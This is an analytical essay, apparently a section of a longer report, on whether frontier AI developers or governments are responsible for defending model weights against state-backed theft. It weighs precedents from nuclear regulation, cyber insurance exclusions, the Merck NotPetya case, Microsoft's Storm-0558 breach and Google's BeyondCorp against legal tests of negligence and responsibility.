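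Besides keeping spies out, a clearance requirement would let the government decide who could work on a subject. A company might hesitate to quarrel with an agency that could withdraw its researchers' clearances. The requirement would also be hard on a company that employs many foreign citizens.

According to Defense One, Anthropic refused to loosen certain limits on how the armed forces could use its models. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, though a judge has temporarily blocked parts of that move. In NSPM-11, the president told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies, one of which is that no company should be able to disable or restrict a system the armed forces depend on. Agencies may make exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, so a company in dispute with the Pentagon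 could still receive warnings about foreign spies.

This is a good reason for a developer to be careful about what it agrees to, but a weaker reason to refuse help altogether. The dispute was about military use, and Anthropic would probably have had it even if it had refused help. A developer can also accept a warning about a suspicious supplier without accepting a clearance system, which gives the government much more control.

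Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said on Marketplace that AI companies hold technology that is key to defence without the security and oversight that people expect of defence contractors, and that some of them might not want that oversight. If she is right, those companies can't easily argue that security against states is the government's job, because they would be asking for its protection while resisting the conditions that normally come with it.

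Security work is expensive and unpopular, so the prospect of government help can also lead managers to postpone it in the hope that a federal programme will pay for it next year. That help may take a long time to arrive, and it wouldn't guarantee security, since government systems get breached too. In November 2026, Nextgov reported that hackers had got into an unclassified intelligence system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

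### Does needing help excuse the rest?

The claim that only governments can defend against state attackers is right about foreign intelligence collection, arrests, sanctions and military defence. It is partly right about vetting, test attacks and hardware, where a company can do a useful but weaker version. It is wrong about access rules, network design and spending, which make up most of what RAND recommends for security levels below SL5.

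In the example of the 500 employees, the company's measure reduced the risk by a lot even when the government did nothing. Someone defending the developers' position could reply that partial security is worthless against a state, because a foreign service that can't get through a well-designed network can always recruit an unvetted employee. That is a strong argument for some tasks, which are useless if another task is left undone. But a limit on outbound data still slows down a recruited employee, and a rule that two people must approve each transfer means the service has to recruit two.

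The reply is also more convincing for top-priority state operations (OC5) than for routine ones (OC4), because a company can discourage routine operations by making an attack take more resources than it is worth.

Because a company needs government help, it can therefore fairly decline to guarantee that it will stop the best intelligence services, but that need doesn't excuse it from doing what it can itself. A developer that has done its share can also say more precisely what it lacks, such as access to immigration records or a tamper-resistant chip that the government won't release. Officials can use those details more easily than a general statement that states are too strong.

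When Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had hoped to coordinate with governments on safeguards too difficult for one company, the White House had not yet made its offer to "willing" developers. The offer doesn't bind competitors or pay for secure data centres, so it removes only part of the difficulty. But developers now have to explain why the help isn't enough or why they haven't accepted it. They could disclose whether they have asked for help with vetting and test attacks without revealing anything about the results.

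## Are other private companies held responsible for break-ins by states?

American regulators excused nuclear plant operators from preparing for enemy attack, and the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members to stop covering certain state-backed cyberattacks. These cases give AI developers limited support. But when Chinese hackers got into Microsoft's email service in 2023, a US government board blamed Microsoft. Google rebuilt its own network after an earlier intrusion from China.

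### Nuclear plants and enemy attack

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two nuclear reactors about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected that Cuba might bomb them during the four decades they were expected to run. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, refused to consider the question, and in 1967 it made its refusal a general rule. Under the rule, which FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* reproduces, an operator doesn't need "design features or other measures" specifically to protect against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person".

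Siegel took the Commission to court and lost. Writing for the court, McGowan (1968) summarized the Commission's reasons in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The Commission argued that civilian companies can't predict what weapons an enemy will use or design a plant to withstand them all. It said Americans traditionally rely on the military for this protection and share the burden as a nation. It also said that much of the relevant information is secret and the rest is unsuitable for a public hearing.

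The Commission had in effect decided that asking operators to prepare for every foreign attack would "stifle utterly the peaceful utilization of atomic energy". McGowan held that Congress had left the Commission free to make that decision, not that the decision was wise.

Frontier developers could use each of the Commission's reasons, but some fit better than others. The argument that protection is impracticable resembles what they say about top-priority state operations (OC5), but it is much weaker for routine ones (OC4). Secrecy is a good reason to keep an inspection private, but not to skip it. The argument about the military fits worst. A bomber has to get past the armed forces to reach a reactor, but a hacker can connect to a developer's network directly, so the company's own controls are the main defence.

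The reactor rule also deals with a different kind of harm. It covers attacks and destructive acts, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the data centre running as before. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the theft of fuel, on which the law was stricter. McGowan found that Congress wanted private companies to keep nuclear materials "secure against loss or diversion" and away from people whose loyalties lay with another country. Anthropic's exclusion of insiders who work for a state would conflict with that aim. McGowan also expected a licence applicant to prove that its plant was secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity".

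The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over licensing, decides which attackers nuclear plants must be able to defeat, rather than the plants' operators. It calls this the design basis threat, and its inspectors stage mock attacks to check that plants meet it. The commission sets security requirements according to how vulnerable the plants are and what an attack could do (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, 2014). Defence contractors similarly have to follow security rules that the Pentagon writes. Anthropic, by contrast, drew up its own list of attackers, can change it, and largely judges for itself whether its defences are good enough.

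A developer that wanted the full nuclear arrangement would therefore have to accept a regulator as well as an exclusion.

### Insurers and state-backed cyberattacks

Lloyd's is a marketplace where groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. In August 2022, Lloyd's told syndicates to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks from their standalone cyber policies, starting in March 2023. It was concerned that too many policyholders might claim at once. Turk (2024), Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, explains in *State backed cyber attack wordings* that a government may launch a cyberattack to disrupt another country, so the attack may be designed to make many things fail together. She accepts that some state-backed attacks don't carry this risk.

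Insurance exclusions for state attacks are a weaker precedent for AI developers than they seem, because an exclusion determines who pays for a loss, not who should have prevented it. If a manufacturer's policy excludes state attacks, the manufacturer bears the loss itself, which gives it more reason to improve its security. A developer that excludes state attackers from its security promises has less reason to improve, since much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Those people never agreed to the exclusion or got a lower premium in exchange.

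Some syndicates called the rule uncompetitive because insurers outside Lloyd's didn't have to follow it, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024). Their objection resembles Anthropic's argument about acting alone, but Lloyd's imposed the rule on all its syndicates anyway.

Insurers have found it hard to agree on which state-backed attacks to exclude. By May 2024 they were using so many different clauses that Turk sorted them into seven types. The strictest excludes every state-backed attack. Others exclude attacks that are part of a war and peacetime attacks that significantly impair a country. Turk banned clauses that covered wartime attacks for victims outside the warring countries, unless the insurer sold that cover separately. Most of these clauses depend partly on how much damage an attack does, which insurers can establish more easily than who ordered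 it.

The best-known lawsuit over such an exclusion involved the drug company Merck and an older clause about war. In 2017 hackers broke into a Ukrainian software company and hid malware, later named NotPetya, in updates to its accounting program, which Merck used in Ukraine. NotPetya spread to about 10,000 of Merck's computers worldwide within 90 seconds of the first infection and eventually reached more than 40,000. Merck put its losses at over $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim, appeals court says*.

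Merck's insurers refused to pay for its losses from a cyberattack, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. The insurers' consultants had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack, but Merck disputed this. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division ruled for Merck without deciding who was responsible. It held that the exclusion required military action, so it didn't apply to an attack on a civilian company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers, whoever carried it out. The court declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion would cover. The ruling came almost six years after the attack.

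Under New Jersey law, judges read insurance exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that they apply. Anthropic's policy is not an insurance contract, but the same rule could fairly apply to it because Anthropic both wrote the exclusion and benefits from it. Under that rule, Anthropic would have to show that a thief worked for a state and had specifically targeted the company.

Even with perfect evidence, that could be difficult. Suppose Anthropic had used the same accounting program as Merck. NotPetya itself would have been in scope under Anthropic's policy, since the updates went to all the program's customers. But the hackers' hidden access also let them collect information from each infected network and send it instructions. They could have noticed an AI developer among their victims and tried to steal its weights. The attack would then have moved out of scope, even though the hackers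 got in through the same security failure.

### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023 a Chinese hacking group known as Storm-0558 read the email of more than 500 people and 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The US government asked its Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry specialists, to find out what had gone wrong.

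When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. Whoever has the key can forge passes for other people. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft missed several chances to make it useless:

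- It replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when the process contributed to a major outage, and then stopped replacing them at all.
- It had no automatic warning that a key still in use was too old.
- Because of a separate flaw, a consumer key also opened business and government accounts.
- It had no system to detect passes that it hadn't issued.

State Department staff noticed the intrusion first, through an alert they had written themselves. It relied on detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the hackers had obtained the key and still didn't know by the end of the Board's review.

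The Board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable" and "should never have occurred", partly by comparing Microsoft with its competitors. Google, for example, recorded many of its passes in a database when it issued them, so it could recognise a forgery. Amazon gave each customer separate keys. Every technical protection that the Board recommended was already used by at least one major cloud company, so Microsoft couldn't argue that they were impossible.

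The FBI and CISA considered Storm-0558 a highly sophisticated state attacker, but the Cyber Safety Review Board did not accept this as an excuse for Microsoft. It also urged Microsoft's leaders to consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until security had substantially improved. A frontier AI developer that followed this advice would have to accept some delay to its next model.

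In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2024), told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report. He said Microsoft had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, and that a third of the individual performance part of top executives' bonuses would depend on it. Semafor contrasted this with an earlier exchange, reported by ProPublica, in which Smith had suggested that customers could have protected themselves by buying more Microsoft products. Microsoft had good reason to sound sorry in 2024, since the government is also an important customer.

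Smith made some of the arguments AI developers make. He told Congress that "no single company can protect a country" from four hostile governments, that companies can only defend against attacks, and that officials should name and punish attackers more consistently. But he asked for this help after accepting responsibility for Microsoft's own mistakes, and he did not use the attackers' strength as a reason to promise less.

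The Board's findings are a limited precedent because Microsoft had neglected precautions that other companies took. The Board didn't have to judge a company that had taken all of them and was still breached. It might well have been more forgiving of a developer that had reached SL4 and lost a model to a foreign intelligence service using methods nobody had seen before.

The case also bears directly on AI because Microsoft is one of the companies that host Claude. The Board was troubled that a second state group, Midnight Blizzard, had got into Microsoft's systems months later. Anthropic later suspected its members of using Claude for espionage.

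### Google's rebuilt network

In December 2009 Google detected a "highly sophisticated and targeted attack" from China, in which hackers stole some of its intellectual property. Google disclosed the attack a few weeks later in *A new approach to China* (2010) and reported that at least twenty other large companies were also targets. One of the hackers' main aims was apparently to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. At the time, Villeneuve thought it was unclear whether the Chinese government was involved (*Google's New Approach*, 2010).

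According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google's analysts have since linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind the 2009 attack. Microsoft and Google had therefore probably faced related attackers. The Board criticised Microsoft because, unlike other cloud companies, it had not rebuilt its login systems between the two attacks.

Google has been frank about its own part in the attack. In a speech at a cybersecurity conference, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, introduced it as a story about "how we got it wrong" (Walker, 2022). Aspen Security Forum's *Innovating to Meet the Challenges of Today–and the Threats of Tomorrow* describes how Google had strong defences around its network but gave people wide access once they were inside. An intruder who got past the outer defences could therefore reach a great deal.

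Google's solution was to stop trusting its own network. Ward (2014) explained in *BeyondCorp* that Google was moving its internal applications onto the internet, so that being connected to the office network gave an employee no advantage. Google's systems instead check the user and the device each time somebody asks for access. Google (2019) said that putting most of the basics in place took several years, and that employees became more productive because they no longer needed a special connection to work outside the office.

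The 2009 attack was probably one of several reasons for the change. Google's *In Madrid, a pitch for "open security"* credits the attack with starting it, while the 2019 account gives more weight to remote work, phones and cloud services. Google also sells products based on the same approach, so it has an interest in presenting the change as a success.

Still, Google slowly made a large change to its security though no law forced its competitors to do the same, and it remained one of the world's leading technology companies. This counts against the idea that a company can't move first without falling behind. It is weaker evidence about the cost of SL5, which would require nearly the opposite design. Google let its staff work from anywhere, which the draft SL5 standard rules out for the most sensitive work, so a company adopting SL5 probably wouldn't see the same gain in productivity.

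### When the victim is a government

Governments have failed to protect some of their own most valuable secrets. Chinese hackers stole records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including files from background checks for security clearances. The agency discovered the theft in 2015. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that had belonged to the NSA. The makers of the NotPetya malware used one of these tools, EternalBlue, to help it spread.

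Like model weights, the NSA tools were powerful, easily copied files that nobody could take back. Other people used them to harm companies that had nothing to do with the leak. If the NSA couldn't keep such files secret, it is unreasonable to expect a commercial company to guarantee that it can. This is the best evidence for the developers' side in these cases.

But the same evidence weakens the claim that governments should take over the job because they would do it better. A clearance system for AI researchers could even help foreign spies if they stole its files, because background checks record debts and personal problems that an intelligence service might exploit.

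After the personnel records were stolen, few people concluded that the agency had no responsibility for protecting them. Its inspectors had warned about weak security for years, and its director resigned within weeks of the full scale of the theft becoming public. Critics blamed the agency for neglecting ordinary precautions, much as the Board later blamed Microsoft.

### Four tests of responsibility

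People can disagree about these cases because they have different ideas of what makes someone responsible. Someone might assign responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whoever created the hazard, whoever profits from it, or whoever has the power to act.

| Test | A reactor bombed by an enemy | Microsoft's signing key | A frontier model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent the harm most cheaply? | Mostly the armed forces | Microsoft | The developer for access and network design; the government for warnings about foreign spies |
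| Who created the hazard? | The operator, by building the reactor | Microsoft, by creating the key and leaving it active | The developer, by training the model |
| Who profits? | The operator and its investors | Microsoft | The developer, its investors and its cloud hosts |
| Who has the power to act? | The armed forces | Microsoft over its keys; the government over retaliation | The developer over its own systems; the government abroad |

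The nuclear operator built the reactor and profits from it, so the tests of hazard and profit would both make the operator responsible for defending it against an enemy attack. Regulators' decision to exempt the operator makes sense only if they cared more about who could stop such an attack, and at what cost. An AI developer that relies on the nuclear precedent has to show that the government could prevent the theft of weights more cheaply than the developer could.

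The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent them. A developer can remove an employee's access to the weights in minutes. To do the same, the government would have to put officials inside the company and teach them who needs access and why. The government can warn about foreign spies at lower cost than a developer can, so this test assigns that task to the government and most of the everyday security work to the developer.

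A developer could fairly object that the thief commits the crime, but courts sometimes hold landlords responsible for break-ins that they could have foreseen and easily prevented. The NSA has now said publicly that foreign intelligence services are targeting AI developers, so a theft would be foreseeable.

If companies are responsible for the hazards they create, it may also be fairer to make them pay for the harm even when they were careful. American nuclear law has moved partly in that direction. McGowan notes that a 1957 law provided private insurance and government indemnities for members of the public hurt in a reactor accident, although it excluded acts of war. Congress could require AI developers to carry similar insurance. But if insurers excluded state-backed theft, as many exclude state-backed cyberattacks, the government would have to cover the loss or leave victims uncompensated.

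A company that earns money sooner because it skipped a precaution has a weak case for making others bear the risk. But the public also benefits from AI, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use the best models. These are reasons for taxpayers to help pay for security, particularly for measures a company wouldn't need for its commercial business, but they don't settle who should do the work.

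In *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that responding to cyberattacks and recovering from them "should stay the government's job". They worry that AI companies have started to fill a gap left by cuts to CISA, for example by finding and fixing flaws in other organisations' software. They think companies have too little incentive to protect the whole country, and that many of the most urgent problems, such as patching fragile systems that can't be switched off, have nothing to do with AI.

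Ji and Lohn's argument is persuasive, but it is about national defence against cyberattacks, not a developer's own network. A hospital whose computers have stopped working needs help from someone with authority over more than one company, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic can leave the protection of Claude's weights to CISA. Ji and Lohn also say that AI companies share responsibility for cyber defence, especially because their technology creates new threats, so quoting only the line about the government's job would be misleading.

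Under the profit and hazard tests, the developer is mainly responsible for defense. Under the cost and power tests, the developer and the government share the work. None of the four tests makes the government solely responsible, even for defending against the most capable attackers.

### A duty to succeed or a duty of effort

A company with a duty to succeed fails whenever a theft happens, however careful it was, while one with a duty of effort fails only if it neglected reasonable precautions. Much of the disagreement about state attackers comes from confusing the two duties. A company can reasonably answer a demand for success by saying that no company can stop a top intelligence service, but that doesn't explain why an old account with access to the weights was still active.

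American courts can decide whether a precaution is reasonable using a test from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If *B* is less than *P* × *L*, a company that skips the precaution is negligent. If the precaution would only make the harm less likely, *P* is the reduction in probability.

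Suppose a top intelligence service has a 50% chance of stealing a model this year, and a new $20 million control would lower the chance to 48%. The control is worth having if the theft would do more than $1 billion of harm, because 2% of $1 billion is $20 million. A developer can therefore have a duty to take precautions against an attacker it will probably fail to stop.

A developer might answer that its precautions are as good as anyone else's. Anthropic made a related point in August when it said that no frontier developer met the standard needed to stop the attackers Anthropic excludes. A comparison like the Board's, of Microsoft with other cloud companies, would then be of little use, because every developer would have the same gap. Hand also addressed this problem, in a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather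 forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The same reasoning would apply to SL4 measures that are already on sale, but not to chips that nobody makes yet.

A developer also needs good records to prove that it made a reasonable effort. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their most important keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. A developer that kept similar logs for its weights could work out what a thief took and perhaps who the thief was. Without logs, it might not be able to show that a state was responsible.

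The Board was also troubled that Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation of the theft and left it uncorrected for more than six months. Telling customers and the government what is known and what isn't costs little compared with building a secure data centre. A developer can do that even if it never promised to stop that kind of attacker.

A duty of effort is vague. With 38 routes to the weights, investigators will almost always find some precaution that the company could have taken to prevent a theft. A developer could reasonably worry that people would judge it with hindsight and turn a duty of effort into a duty to succeed.

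The nuclear system avoids much of this by combining the two duties. A plant must be able to defeat attackers that the regulator defines in advance, but it doesn't have to prepare for a foreign air force. An AI regulator could similarly require the developers of the most capable models to withstand routine state operations, and test whether they can. If a top-priority operation then succeeded against a company that had passed its inspections, the company would have a much better claim that defending against such operations was the government's responsibility.
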